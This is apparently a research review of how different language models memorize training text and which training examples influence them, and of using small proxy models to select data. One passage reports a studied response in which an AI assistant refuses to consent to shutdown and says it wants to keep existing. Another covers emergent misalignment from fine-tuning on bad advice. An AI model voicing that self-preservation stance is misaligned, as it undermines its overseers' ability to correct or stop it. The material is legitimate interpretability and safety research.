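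Tokens in memorized sequences tend to be more common than those in other sequences. Once the study adjusted for corpus size, the token frequencies of memorized text were largely the same for Pythia, OpenLLaMA, OLMo 1 and OLMo 2. StarCoder, which was trained only on code, was the exception. The tool used to count tokens did not cover OLMo 3. Structured text such as code and mathematics made up a large share of memorized sequences in every family.

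The amounts memorized varied much more. StarCoder's memorization rate reached nearly 10% and was up to 100 times OLMo 1's. Better models did not necessarily memorize at a higher rate. OLMo 3 had a lower rate than OLMo 2 at the same size, which the study attributes to OLMo 3's larger training corpus.

Differences between corpora can't explain all of this variation. OLMo 1 and OLMo 2 trained on text from several of the same sources, and the study sampled 300,000 sequences from each source for each model. These are the numbers memorized by the two 7B models:

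| Source | OLMo 1 7B | OLMo 2 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Program code | 3,952 | 13,729 |
| Mathematical code | 679 | 7,515 |
| Mathematical web pages | 981 | 5,035 |
| Scientific preprints | 92 | 3,603 |
| Academic papers (the peS2o collection) | 66 | 14 |

Of these five sources, both models memorized code the most, which suggests that code is relatively easy to memorize. But OLMo 2 memorized 39 times as many sequences from the preprints as OLMo 1 did, and only about a fifth as many from peS2o. The sampled passages differed between the two models, and the versions of each source may differ too. Still, a memorization rate measured on one family is a poor estimate for another, even when both trained on the same kind of text.

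The families also differ internally. The study disabled attention heads, the parts of a transformer that draw information from other positions in the text, and recorded which ones the model needed to reproduce a memorized sequence. These heads were in similar layers in models of the same family, but in less similar layers across unrelated families. This fits Borkar and colleagues' emphasis on inductive bias. However, two models could use different layers to reproduce the same passage, so the difference in layers doesn't show that they memorize different text.

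### Memorized or merely predictable

Two models may complete the same passage because it is easy to guess. In *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, Cooper and colleagues measured how often one model completes passages by guessing. They gave OLMo 2 32B the first 50 tokens of 5,000 Wikipedia passages from its training period, and of 5,000 passages from entries dated after its training data ended. The model could not have memorized the newer passages, so its success rate on them measures how often it succeeds by prediction alone.

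| Length of continuation | Passages from the training period | Newer passages |
|---|---|---|
| 10 tokens | 7.54% | 1.84% |
| 50 tokens | 0.74% | 0.04% |

For 10-token continuations, prediction could account for about 24% of the apparent memorization (1.84/7.54). For 50-token continuations, it accounts for almost none, and the single match behind the 0.04% was actually in the training data. The 32-token test in *A Comparative Analysis* is between these lengths, so its results may include some predictable text.

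The memorized web examples in Borkar and colleagues' study were unusually compressible, so ordinary Wikipedia passages would be a poor control for them. A fair control would use equally repetitive pages written after all the models were trained. Any competent model may easily predict some of the 50-token continuations on such pages, such as the next lines of a numbered list, without having seen them.

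Zero overlap is even more surprising because some text is predictable. Every model family should be able to continue a simple list, even one it hasn't memorized. If the large models shared nothing, then none of the tens of thousands of examples reproduced by either OLMo 2 or Qwen 3 was predictable enough for the other model to complete. It seems more likely that the comparison missed examples that both models reproduced.

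The text a model can complete without having trained on it can also vary between training runs. *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On* (2025) describes an experiment in which researchers removed a model's memorized sequences from the training data and trained the model again. The new model could still complete some of them. Models from further runs on the same filtered data completed similar numbers of sequences but rather different sets, with a smaller core in common. Cooper and colleagues object that near copies of the removed text probably remained in the data. Either way, this variation shows why comparisons between model families need to use the overlap between runs of the same model as a ceiling.

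Predictability is a much smaller problem for books. Cooper and colleagues compared books in Llama 3.1 70B's training data with books by the same authors published after the data was collected. After removing quotations from older sources, they took the highest probability the model gave to any 50-token stretch of the new book as the limit for predicting text it hadn't seen. That limit was at most 10⁻²¹. Passages with probabilities above it covered 68.5% of *The Da Vinci Code*.

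The model would almost never produce most of those passages. Passages that it would very likely reproduce within 100,000 attempts covered only 12.3% of the book. Two families might therefore both retain information about a passage even if only one is likely to output it. The gap between Llama and Qwen on *The Alchemist* reflects what one can extract at a fixed threshold, and may overstate the difference in what the models have memorized.

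### Earlier evidence from image classifiers

In 2020, Feldman and Zhang used their subtraction score to compare memorization across architectures on CIFAR-100. Every network draws its training data from the same numbered photographs, which avoids the problem of matching text. They trained 2,000 networks of each design on random subsets of the data, then compared ResNet-50 with ResNet-18, Inception and DenseNet. They also compared it with a second set of 2,000 ResNet-50 networks, to estimate the most agreement they could expect between designs.

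The two sets of ResNet-50 networks agreed very closely on which images were memorized. Agreement between different architectures was also high, but their scores differed more when their accuracies were further apart. Feldman and Zhang concluded that architecture may matter little if the networks are about equally accurate. Two random sets of 18,099 images from 50,000 would have a Jaccard similarity of 0.22, so at the threshold that gives sets of this size, only a fairly high figure shows real agreement.

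All four designs are convolutional, and memorizing a label is much simpler than reproducing a paragraph, so we can't infer from the result whether Pythia and Qwen 3 memorize the same web pages. But it shows that different architectures can memorize much the same examples when they train from scratch on identical data and the experimenter averages out seed noise. Given this pattern, it would be surprising if one architecture tended not to memorize the examples that another did.

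### An experiment that would settle the question

A decisive experiment would train every model from scratch on the same documents and vary the architecture and the tokenizer separately. With two architectures, two tokenizers and three seeds for each combination, it would require 12 training runs. The experimenters could add new passages to the data once, ten times or a hundred times to measure the effect of duplication. They would keep similar passages out of the training data to control for how predictable the text is.

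Researchers could prompt every model with the first 40 words of a passage and measure the probability it assigns to the entire next 40 words, instead of checking whether its output matches them exactly.

The comparisons would then separate the possible causes:

- Two seeds of the same model give the ceiling.
- Models that share an architecture but not a tokenizer show the effect of tokenization.
- Models that share a tokenizer but not an architecture show the effect of architecture.
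- Passages with one copy and passages with a hundred copies show whether agreement depends on duplication.

Models that could be used for part of the tokenizer comparison already exist. In *TokSuite*, Altıntaş, Ehghaghi and colleagues (2025) trained 14 language models of about a billion parameters each, with the same architecture, dataset and starting parameters but different tokenizers. They studied how well the models handle typing errors, unusual characters and other variations in text, but did not report on memorization.

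A fair test of two *TokSuite* models would include only documents that appeared equally often in both models' training data. Each model trained on about 100 billion tokens, but the amount of text in those tokens depends on the tokenizer. It was about 100 gigabytes for a tokenizer that treats every byte as a token and 471 gigabytes for the tokenizer of Google's Gemma 2. Altıntaş and colleagues also trained four models on equal amounts of text, and these would suit the test better.

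Checking the count of zero would take far less work. If Borkar and colleagues' fine-tuned models still exist, someone could test all of them on the same character spans and count the examples each pair of families shares. If the count rose to the chance level or above, the original below-chance overlap would have come from how the text was cut and matched. If it stayed at zero for OLMo 2 7B and Qwen 3 8B, the two families really would share fewer memorized examples than chance predicts, and inductive bias as usually understood would not explain why.

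## Agreement on which examples are influential

In experiments, a small model usually predicts well how changing the dataset will affect a larger one. Different models' rankings of single examples overlap only partly, but choosing examples by another model's ranking usually still works better than choosing them at random. There was reason to expect worse transfer, because influence scores come from each model's own gradients. The scores also depend on the behaviour being explained, so two models can agree on which examples influence one behaviour and disagree about another.

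### Whole datasets

In *Small-to-Large Generalization*, Khaddaj, Engstrom and Mądry (2025) trained language models of 40 million to 760 million parameters on ten datasets. Six came from single sources, such as Wikipedia, and automatic methods for selecting documents produced the other four. Larger models trained on proportionally more text. A model with 57 million parameters had about 13 times fewer parameters than the largest model and trained on about 13 times less text, so it used 175 times less compute.

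They then measured every model's loss on six test sets. For each test set, the table shows R², the share of the variation in the 760M model's loss across the ten datasets that the 57M model's loss accounts for.

| Test set | Task | R² |
|---|---|---|
| C4 | Predicting general web text | 0.99 |
| HellaSwag | Choosing a sensible continuation | 0.99 |
| LAMBADA | Predicting the last word of a passage | 0.97 |
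| TriviaQA | General-knowledge questions | 0.97 |
| The Pile | Predicting text from many sources | 0.89 |
| SQuAD | Questions about a given passage | 0.65 |

The 40M models, which used 370 times less compute than the largest model, still tracked it well on four test sets but not on SQuAD or TriviaQA. The 57M models tracked it almost perfectly on TriviaQA, so a proxy can become unreliable quite suddenly as it gets smaller.

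A model can be a useful proxy even if it does the task badly. On HellaSwag, some small models did no better than guessing, but their losses rose and fell with those of the large model. Loss can fall when a model gives the right answer slightly more probability, even if it still chooses the wrong one.

Two models can agree that Wikipedia is more useful than program code but disagree almost completely about which Wikipedia articles are useful, so agreement about whole datasets is a much weaker result than agreement about examples. Suppose an example's influence is the sum of two independent parts. One part is the same for both models and for every example from the same source, and its variance between sources is 0.05. The other is specific to the example and the model, and its variance is 1. The two models' scores for single examples would then correlate at 0.05/1.05, or about 0.05, but their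 average scores over 1,000 examples from each source would correlate at 0.05/0.051, or about 0.98.

Khaddaj and colleagues also compared the small and large models' losses on individual test questions. The losses agreed closely on most HellaSwag questions and less closely on SQuAD questions. Although this comparison looks at individual test questions, it still uses the same ten training datasets and doesn't rank any training examples.

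### Borrowed scores for image classifiers

To test scores for single training examples, Khaddaj and colleagues turned to image classifiers and the linear datamodeling score, which tests predictions made by adding up influence scores. Suppose four training photographs have these influences on a network's output for a new picture of a great white shark:

- a great white shark: +4
- another great white shark: +2
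- an empty beach: 0
- a tiger shark: −3

There are six ways to choose two of the photographs, with predicted totals of 6, 4, 2, 1, −1 and −3. The experimenter trains a network on each pair and ranks the six actual outputs. The datamodeling score is the rank correlation between the predicted and actual orders, which is 0.94 if the only difference is that two neighbours are swapped. Real tests average the score over many test images.

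Khaddaj and colleagues used TRAK, a gradient-based method, to compute influence scores for convolutional networks of many widths, then used each network's scores to predict the outputs of the widest network. On ImageNet, the widest network's own influence scores achieved a datamodeling score of 0.21, and those from networks up to 1,000 times smaller achieved at least 0.19. On CIFAR-10, the predictions became much worse only when the influence scores came from a network more than 1,000 times smaller than the widest one.

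Borrowed scores worked almost as well as the network's own, but neither worked very well. Khaddaj and colleagues attribute the low figures to weaknesses in current estimation methods and to randomness in training. They warn that a better method might show a different relationship with model size.

Because these figures are low, the test also provides little evidence about whether the two lists of scores agree. With random subsets of a fixed size, the totals predicted from two lists correlate exactly as strongly as the lists themselves. If one list's totals correlate with the actual outputs at 0.21 and the other's at 0.19, the correlation between the lists could be anywhere from −0.92 to almost 1. The best evidence of agreement is that, for a test photograph of a great white shark, networks of three widths had many of the same great whites among their most helpful training examples and many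 of the same tiger sharks among their most harmful. The few cases displayed don't show how often this happens, but they make it unlikely that the small and large networks arrived at similar scores by relying on unrelated examples.

### More abstract influences in larger language models

The findings differ for large language models and more complicated behaviour. Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023), in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, estimated the influence of training examples in models with 810 million, 6.4 billion, 22 billion and 52 billion parameters. They searched at least 10 million passages from the pretraining data for those that most increased the probability of a given response.

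In one response, an AI assistant refused to consent to being shut down and said it wanted to continue existing. For the 810M model, the 20 most influential passages all shared short strings of words with the response but had little or nothing to do with its meaning. One was about a government's right to "continue existing" after losing its majority. For the 52B model, the most influential passage was a science-fiction scene in which a computer named Hal pleads with a crew to stay. Another described a man close to death in a desert. These passages shared few words with the response but had the same theme of wanting to survive.

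In another response, the assistant rejected a proposal to trade some harmlessness for more helpfulness, saying it would cause "a race to the bottom". An influential passage for the 810M model used the same phrase in a discussion of parody and misinformation. The most influential passage for the 52B model explained how to design an AI system's objectives so that the system avoids causing damage.

Grosse and colleagues compared the passages by reading them and did not report how much the lists overlapped, so we don't know how many passages models of different sizes shared, or how much a list would have changed if the same size of model had been trained with a new seed. But the change from shared words to shared themes appeared in many queries, including ones about programming and mathematics, so seed noise is unlikely to be the main cause.

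The small model's list was more sensible for a simple fact. For the statement that inflation is often measured with the Consumer Price Index, an influential passage for the 810M model was an economics text that states exactly this. A small proxy may therefore be more useful for tracing facts than attitudes or styles of reasoning, though one factual example is weak evidence of this.

These findings don't contradict those of Khaddaj and colleagues, whose largest language model was smaller than the smallest one here. It may also be that recognizing a shark depends on similar photographs at any network size, while connecting a shutdown request with a story about Hal requires a more capable model. Grosse and colleagues were also unsure how far their conclusions applied to the assistant that wrote many of the responses, which was larger than all four models they analysed.

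### Which bad advice causes broader harm

Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) compared the influence of training examples across model families in *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*. They studied emergent misalignment, in which a model fine-tuned on one narrow kind of harmful material starts to behave badly in unrelated situations. They fine-tuned 11 models from the OLMo 3, Qwen 2.5, Qwen 3 and Llama 3 families on 5,900 examples of bad advice about cars, careers or education. They asked each model 44 other questions, such as what it would do as ruler of the world, and had another model judge the answers.

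All 11 models became misaligned, but some examples contributed more than others. After training on the career advice, OLMo 3 7B gave misaligned answers about 45% of the time. Removing a random fifth of the examples barely changed this rate. Removing the fifth with the highest influence scores reduced it to about 40%, and removing the fifth with the lowest scores raised it to almost 55%. Paulo and colleagues trained 12 models for each condition, with different seeds and data orders, so a single unusual run is unlikely to explain these differences.

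Influence rankings were only partly similar across models. For the car advice, most rank correlations between models were 0.3 to 0.6. For the career and education advice, some pairs of models had negative correlations. Rankings from two fine-tuning runs of the same model correlated at 0.75 to 0.85. If we take 0.8 as the reliability of a single run, correcting for noise raises the range for car advice only to about 0.38 to 0.75. Noise can't explain the negative correlations either, since the correction doesn't change their sign.

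That ceiling may be a little too high for comparing model designs, because runs of the same model started from the same pretrained parameters, while different models were pretrained separately. Two copies of one design pretrained with different seeds might have an agreement below 0.8, so some of the apparent difference between models could come from randomness in pretraining.

Paulo and colleagues point out that correlations can mislead because nobody knows the true influence of each example, so they retrained models after removing examples chosen with another model's scores. They compared misalignment after removing the least influential fifth of examples with misalignment after removing the most influential fifth. For OLMo 3 7B on career advice, the gap was about 15 percentage points when they used its own scores. Scores from Qwen and Llama models usually produced a gap too, but a smaller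 one. For Qwen 3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B, the gap was also generally largest with the model's own scores.

Scores could also transfer well from one model to another but not in reverse, and models closer in size were not always better sources. Within Qwen 2.5, the 1.5B model was the best source for the 3B model, but scores from the 14B model recovered only half of the gap when used on the 7B model. A rank correlation can't measure the difference between directions, because it has the same value in both.

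A ranking made with one model may work for another partly because some examples are more obviously bad than others. Highly influential advice was somewhat more likely to be overconfident and plainly wrong. One such answer told a landscaper who wanted to become an interior designer to spend six months watching home renovation shows. One of the least influential answers only recommended a beginners' course to an engineer with 14 years of experience.

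To test this explanation, Paulo and colleagues also ranked the examples with WildGuard, a classifier that rates how harmful a text is without using any information about the model being trained. WildGuard's ranking predicted some of the effect on misalignment, but for most models it predicted less than the model's own influence scores did. A transfer test should include a baseline like this, because if influence scores from another model don't beat a simple classifier, there is no need for that model's gradients.

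### Which examples teach a model to decline

In *From Reweighting to Rewriting*, Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) examined how fine-tuning teaches models to decline questions that have no reliable answer. They fine-tuned OLMo 2 1B, OLMo 2 7B, Qwen 3.5 2B and Gemma 3 4B on the same 64,000 examples of instructions and responses. For each model, they selected the 1,600 examples with the most positive estimated influence on declining and the 1,600 with the most negative.

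Two random selections of 1,600 examples would share 2.5% of their members, or 40 examples. The two OLMo 2 models had the highest overlaps of any pair among the four models, sharing 41.5% of their most positive examples (664) and 49.5% of their most negative ones (792).

Gemma 3 4B's ranking was partly the reverse of the other models' rankings. Its most negative examples overlapped by 15.2% with the most positive examples for OLMo 2 1B, 14.0% with those for OLMo 2 7B and 12.5% with those for Qwen 3.5 2B, or five to six times the chance level. Some of the same examples were apparently relevant to Gemma and the other models, but with opposite predicted effects. A team that used Gemma's scores to encourage a behaviour in one of the other models could therefore add some examples that discourage it.

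Part of the agreement probably comes from topic. Only some of the 64,000 examples relate to unanswerable questions, and Luo and colleagues found that examples at both ends of the ranking were more closely related to that topic than average. If, for illustration, 6,400 examples were relevant and every model chose its 1,600 from them at random, any two selections would share about 25%. The OLMo 2 models shared considerably more than that, but Gemma's overlaps with the wrong end were below 25%.

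When Luo and colleagues removed the examples selected by the scores or doubled their weight, the effects were small and sometimes in the wrong direction. These changes rarely worked better than the same changes to random examples. Rewriting the selected responses worked much better. The table shows how often each model declined unanswerable questions after training with 1,600 responses replaced by refusals. The last two columns show results for responses selected using each model's own scores.

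| Model | No change | Random examples rewritten | Most positive rewritten | Most negative rewritten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 1B | 35% | 39% | 43% | 49% |
| Qwen 3.5 2B | 48% | 48% | 56% | 63% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 42% | 47% | 63% | 49% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 47% | 50% | 60% | 63% |

Rewriting the most negative examples had the largest effect on every model except Gemma, which fits with its partly reversed ranking.

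Luo and colleagues then used OLMo 2 1B's selections to rewrite training data for the other three models. These selections generally had much larger effects than random ones. They were weaker or stronger than the target model's own selections depending on the model, which end of the ranking they came from and the stage of training. This is useful for anyone who can only score data with a 1B model. The experiment shows that the selected examples are good places to insert new answers, but not that the original answers had the influence the scores predicted.

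### Does the model family matter?

Luo and colleagues found the highest overlap between models in the same family, while Paulo and colleagues found no clear family effect. The two studies measure agreement differently, but we can put their results on roughly the same scale. If scores are normally distributed, a correlation of 0.3 corresponds to an overlap of about 9% in the top 2.5% of examples, and a correlation of 0.6 to about 25%. The overlaps of 41.5% and 49.5% between the OLMo 2 models correspond to correlations of about 0.78 and 0.84. By this rough conversion, the OLMo 2 models agreed about as well as two fine-tuning runs of a single model did in the study of bad advice.

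The high overlap between the two OLMo 2 models is striking, but they are the only pair from a single family among the six pairs that the four models form. They also had the same learning rate, which sets how far the parameters move at each step. Qwen and Gemma had different rates, and Gemma's was less than a third of the OLMo 2 rate. The high overlap could therefore reflect the shared training settings as well as the shared design and pretraining data. Without a second run of each model, we also don't know how high the overlap could have been.

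Paulo and colleagues studied 55 pairs of models, 12 of them within the same family, and tested transfer by retraining. Their evidence on family is broader than Luo and colleagues', but their method could have hidden a family effect because they computed influence on answers that each fine-tuned model had written itself. If one model gave reckless medical advice and another expressed contempt for humanity, the scores would measure influence on different behaviours. Luo and colleagues used the same 300 questions and target answers for every model, which makes their comparison fairer.

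The training examples also differed. Each bad-advice dataset covered one subject, and its examples had much the same format, so models had to agree on fine distinctions between examples. In the mixed instruction data, models could agree on many examples just by recognizing which ones involved uncertainty.

A model from the same family is therefore a reasonable first choice for a proxy, but the evidence is too weak for a team to skip the retraining test. A model from another family was sometimes a better source of scores than a same-family model of a different size.

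### How reliable are the estimates?

Some disagreement between models may come from errors in the influence scores. In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) tested for such errors using small language models with the GPT-2 architecture. They chose a property, such as a grammatical construction, and trained one model on a full corpus and another on the same corpus without the sentences that had it. If only the first model learned the property, those sentences must have mattered, and an accurate influence method should rank some of them among the most influential.

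The table shows the share of the top ten sentences that had the property, taking the best result from three methods. To isolate the property, Sindlinger and colleagues ranked sentences by how much more they influenced a correct test sentence than a nearly identical incorrect one.

| Property | Example | Best share in the top ten |
|---|---|---|
| "There" with a quantity | "There are few cars" | 86% |
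| Reflexive pronouns | "The boy hurt himself" | 30% |
| Facts, mixed public-domain and openly licensed text | Paris is the capital of France | 35% |
| Facts, Wikipedia | Paris is the capital of France | 26% |

A sentence without the property isn't necessarily a mistake. "The boy hurt his knee" may help a model learn that "boy" goes with "himself". Mistakes are even harder to judge for facts. After Sindlinger and colleagues removed the sentences that mentioned both parts of a fact, along with many that mentioned only one, the models still answered at least 80% as many of the tested facts correctly. Models evidently learn or guess some facts from less direct evidence.

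Other errors came from the method. Sindlinger and colleagues scaled all gradients to the same length so that a few unusually large ones would not dominate. This gave extra weight to single words in very short sentences. For the Wikipedia model, 22% of the top ten sentences for factual queries had no finite verb, and some were little more than a place and a date. The method might rank such fragments highly for two different models, and this shared error could make the models appear to agree.

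The choice of method also matters. The simplest method, gradient similarity, compares the gradients of the training and test examples without using the Hessian, which describes the curvature of the loss. It was consistently the weakest of the three. K-FAC, which uses a compact approximation of the Hessian, was best for grammar, and TrackStar, which corrects the gradients in another way, was best for facts. Grosse and colleagues likewise found that a simple method closely related to gradient similarity selected passages with no apparent connection to the query, while a refined version of K-FAC selected passages that clearly shared words with the query in the same 810M model.

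Paulo and colleagues compared models using gradient similarity, whereas Luo and colleagues used the refined K-FAC method. This difference could partly explain why Paulo and colleagues found lower agreement. In OLMo 3 7B, however, the two methods were about equally good at selecting which bad advice to remove, so using the weaker method may have mattered less for that model.

The correction for noise accounts only for errors that change with the seed, so it can't remove a method's consistent biases. If a method overrates short answers in every run of Llama and long answers in every run of Qwen, each model's scores will have high reliability, and the error will still look like a real difference between the models after the correction. Repeating the comparison with another influence method is a better check, as is retraining, which measures the examples' actual effects.

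Two models' lists of most influential examples can overlap little even when the influence estimates are perfect, if many examples contribute. Suppose 1,000 passages each have the same influence on a response in both models. If each model's top ten is chosen at random from these passages, the two lists will share 0.1 passages on average. Grosse and colleagues found that real influence is less evenly spread. In their 22B model, the most influential 1% of passages accounted for 12% to 52% of the total positive influence, depending on the query. But even the top passages usually had small effects, and responses seemed to depend on a great many passages. Comparing longer lists, or the total influence of each kind of passage, is therefore fairer than comparing the top ten.

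Sindlinger and colleagues used one architecture and one seed for each amount of training text, so their percentages may not apply to other models. Results were generally similar for their smaller and larger models, except on reflexive pronouns, where the methods found more sentences with the property in models trained on less text.

### Influence changes during training

Most of these methods examine a finished model, but an example's effect also depends on when the model trained on it. Nishida, Kiyomaru and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Task-Agnostic Training Data Influence Across Language Model Pretraining*, measured how much each step moves a model towards its final parameters:

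contribution of a step = (distance to the final parameters before it)² − (distance after it)²

One measure of influence uses gradients to divide each training step's contribution among the examples in that step. A negative value means that an example moved the model's parameters away from their final values. The measure doesn't require choosing a behaviour to study, but distance between parameters is only an indirect guide to what a model does.

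Nishida and colleagues applied the measure to six Pythia models with 70 million to 12 billion parameters, and to 12 more runs at two sizes with different seeds. Passages related to literature contributed relatively more early in training, and passages about science and technology contributed more later. This pattern appeared at all sizes, though the changes tended to come later in smaller models. It also appeared across seeds, except in one 410-million-parameter run that the model's developers had already flagged as faulty. Changing the data order altered the pattern somewhat more than changing the starting parameters did.

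This agreement is about subjects, much like the agreement about datasets that Khaddaj and colleagues found. Nishida and colleagues did not report whether the same passages scored high for different models. All the models belonged to closely related families with nearly the same training data, so other families may show a different pattern.

The individual scores are also less certain early in training. Computing them exactly requires the parameters at every step, but developers usually publish only occasional checkpoints. For the 70M model, Nishida and colleagues found that the rank correlation between exact and approximate scores was 0.59 early in training, 0.81 in the middle and 0.95 late. Two models' approximate early scores would therefore disagree somewhat even if their exact scores were identical.

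The ranking of influential examples also depends on the choice of endpoint. In the 1.4B model, measuring progress towards the parameters at step 140,000 instead of the final step, 143,000, left the ranking almost unchanged, with a correlation of 0.997, but using a much earlier endpoint produced a very different ranking. Because rankings can differ this much within one model, a comparison between models should use similar stages of training.

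The results changed again when Nishida and colleagues measured influence on a specific behaviour, the loss for science texts. Science passages then dominated the top of the ranking early in training, although the general measure had ranked them low at that stage. Even within one model, therefore, the same passage can be among the most influential or the least, depending on the behaviour measured and the stage of training.

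## Using one model's scores to choose training data for another

Choosing training data requires less agreement between models than tracing the cause of one answer. Examples chosen using one model's scores (the proxy) only need to teach the target model more than a random selection of the same size would. They usually have, sometimes even when the proxy's scores barely correlated with the target's own. Proxies are less dependable for choosing between two good datasets, because a small change in the proxy's training settings can reverse the ranking.

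A typical selection has five steps:

1. Choose a proxy model and decide whether it will rank single examples or whole datasets.
2. Train the proxy on candidate data and compute the scores.
3. Select the data to keep, and draw a random selection of the same size for comparison.
4. Train a model between the proxy and the target in size on each selection.
5. If the scored selection clearly wins, train the target on it.

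### Choosing a proxy

A smaller proxy needs less compute, but the saving has a limit. In *Selection via Proxy*, Coleman, Yeh and colleagues (2019) used ResNet-20 to choose CIFAR-10 photographs for ResNet-164, a much deeper network of similar design. ResNet-20 trained in 26 minutes and had an error rate of 7.6%, while ResNet-164 took four hours and reached about 5.1%. They kept the half of the photographs that the small network forgot most often and trained the large network on those, with no significant increase in its error. The whole process took 2 hours 20 minutes. Training ResNet-164 on the 25,000 selected photographs took most of that time, so an even faster proxy would have saved little more.

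Khaddaj and colleagues tested how small a proxy can be when the target is a language model. Their target had 760 million parameters, and their proxies had 125 million, 350 million and 760 million. The pool held 80 million passages, or 160 billion tokens, and training the target required only about a tenth of it. They used each proxy's influence scores to estimate how much every passage would reduce the loss on a task, either LAMBADA or SQuAD, then kept the passages with the largest estimated reductions.

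Training data selected by any of the proxies gave the target much higher accuracy than randomly selected data. This was true even of the 125M model, whose training used about 34 times less compute than the target's. The gain began to shrink when the proxy's training used about four times less compute, roughly the level of the 350M model. The fourfold figure is a rough guide because it comes from only three model sizes and two tasks.

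A proxy from another family can also work. In *LESS*, Xia, Malladi and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on a random 5% of about 270,000 examples of instructions and responses, then computed the model's gradient on all 270,000. They compared these gradients with the model's gradients on a few sample questions from a benchmark and kept the 5% of examples that matched best. The table shows the accuracy of two other models after training on various selections. MMLU consists of exam questions, TyDiQA tests reading in several languages, and BBH tests reasoning.

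| Target | Benchmark | Random 5% | 5% chosen by Llama 2 7B | 5% chosen by the target | All the data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 13B | MMLU | 53.4 | 54.6 | 54.0 | 54.5 |
| Llama 2 13B | TyDiQA | 53.0 | 57.5 | 54.6 | 54.3 |
| Llama 2 13B | BBH | 47.0 | 49.9 | 50.6 | 50.8 |
| Mistral 7B | MMLU | 60.0 | 60.6 | 61.8 | 60.4 |
| Mistral 7B | TyDiQA | 56.9 | 61.7 | 60.3 | 57.7 |
| Mistral 7B | BBH | 54.5 | 56.0 | 56.0 | 53.0 |

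Training data chosen with Llama 2 7B's scores beat randomly chosen data in all six cases, by an average of 2.6 points. Data chosen with the target models' own scores beat random data by 2.1 points. With three runs per condition, the 0.5-point difference is too small to mean much, but using another model's scores evidently did little harm to the targets' results.

The gains depended almost entirely on the brief fine-tuning. When Xia and colleagues skipped it and used Llama 2 7B's gradients to select data for the same model, its average accuracy was 46.2, barely above the 46.0 for random data. With the fine-tuning, it was 49.3. Computing the gradients took about 48 hours on one GPU, but a team can store and reuse them for other tasks and targets.

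Model family seems to matter little for broad skills like these. It may matter more for a specific behaviour. Luo and colleagues found that Gemma's ranking of examples that teach a model to decline questions was partly the reverse of other models' rankings.

### Why weak agreement can be enough

The selections in Khaddaj and colleagues' experiment worked even though the scores from the three proxy sizes were only weakly correlated. The rank correlations were 0.16 to 0.28 for LAMBADA and 0.05 to 0.09 for SQuAD.

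Suppose models A and B agree better, with scores that correlate at 0.5. A team has 10,000 documents for training B and removes the 2,000 that A scores lowest. If both sets of scores are normally distributed, B would rank the removed documents as follows.

| Position in B's ranking | Removed using A's scores | Removed at random |
|---|---|---|
| Worst 2,000 | 871 | 400 |
| Middle 6,000 | 1,045 | 1,200 |
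| Best 2,000 | 84 | 400 |

The team would have kept more than half of the removed documents if it had used B's own scores, so the selection is a poor match for B's list. But it removes few of B's best documents. The removed documents average 0.7 standard deviations below B's mean score, compared with 1.4 for a selection based on B's scores, so the team gets half the possible improvement in average score. For normally distributed scores, this fraction equals the correlation between the two models' scores, however many documents the team removes.

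The target model's scores are noisy too, so a low correlation with them can make a proxy look worse than it is. Suppose every passage has one true value, the same for both models, and each model's scores correlate with it at 0.4. If their errors are independent, the two sets of scores correlate at 0.4 × 0.4, or 0.16. The models' top tenths would share only about 16% of their passages, against 10% by chance. But selecting by either model's scores would capture 40% of the possible gain, so the proxy would select data as well as the target does.

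This could explain the LAMBADA result, but without a same-model ceiling we can't tell how much of the disagreement was noise.

Many passages are also interchangeable. Khaddaj and colleagues show examples of the passages most helpful for SQuAD according to each proxy model. They include a transcript of questions and answers for the 125M proxy, a quiz about Australia for the 350M proxy, and a city's answers to residents' questions for the 760M proxy. Any of these might help a model learn to answer questions about a passage.

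Removing obvious rubbish requires even less agreement between the models. Suppose that 500 of the 10,000 documents are garbled, and that both models score them three standard deviations below the rest on average. If the models' scores are otherwise unrelated, the overall correlation is only 0.30. Removing the 2,000 documents that A scores lowest would still remove about 490 of the 500 garbled ones. It would also remove about 1,500 good documents, which would be a random sample with respect to B's scores. Losing them matters little if the team has plenty of data.

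### How much to keep

When the pool of training data is much larger than the target model can use, as in Khaddaj and colleagues' experiment, the team has to leave most of it out anyway. With a fixed dataset, every removal leaves the target model with fewer distinct examples, and the amount a team can safely remove varies widely.

Coleman and colleagues could remove half of CIFAR-10 without increasing the target's error, but hardly any of ImageNet. They also tried Amazon product reviews, using as the proxy fastText, a simple word-based classifier that trained in under ten minutes on an ordinary processor, while the target took 16 hours 40 minutes. For telling positive reviews from negative ones, they could remove 20% of the 3.6 million reviews with a 0.1-point increase in error. For predicting the number of stars, the selection method itself didn't work, since neither the proxy's selections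 nor the target's own beat random ones.

A small share of the data can be enough if a team wants one particular skill. Training on the 5% of examples selected using Llama 2 7B gave better results than training on the full dataset in five of the six cases above. But Xia and colleagues selected examples for each benchmark and then tested the models on that same benchmark. A general assistant trained on the same 5% might lose other skills, so a team that wants broad ability should keep more of the data.

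The team also has to decide which end of the ranking to keep. Coleman and colleagues kept the photographs with the most forgetting events, because a network needs few examples of what is easy to learn. In the invented set of 1,000 photographs, that rule would keep the sphynx but also the tabby labelled "dog". On a dataset with many labelling mistakes, the selected photographs would contain a higher share of wrong labels than the full set. Dropping the most-forgotten photographs instead would remove the mislabelled tabby but lose the sphynx too. Checking a sample of the most-forgotten photographs by hand would show which risk is greater.

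Influence scores can also overrate redundant examples. Xia and colleagues point out that their method treats the benefits of examples as if they simply added up, so two copies of a helpful page both score highly, although the model may learn little from the second. Removing near-copies before the final selection leaves more room for other examples.

### Ranking whole datasets

A team can train a small model on each candidate dataset and see which model does best, instead of scoring examples. This measures the effect of the data directly, but it can't find the good pages in a poor source. A team can also combine the two methods, using example scores to build several candidate datasets and small training runs to choose among them.

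Magnusson, Tai and colleagues (2025), in *DataDecide*, measured how often the better of two datasets for a small model is also better for a larger one. They trained models of 14 sizes, from 4 million to 1 billion parameters, on 25 datasets with three seeds, and ranked the datasets by average accuracy on ten multiple-choice benchmarks. For about 80% of the 300 pairs of datasets, the one that was better for a 150M model was also better for the 1B model. A 150M run takes about 2% of the compute of a 1B run. In most of the other 60 or so pairs, the two datasets were probably similar in quality, so picking the wrong one would do little harm.

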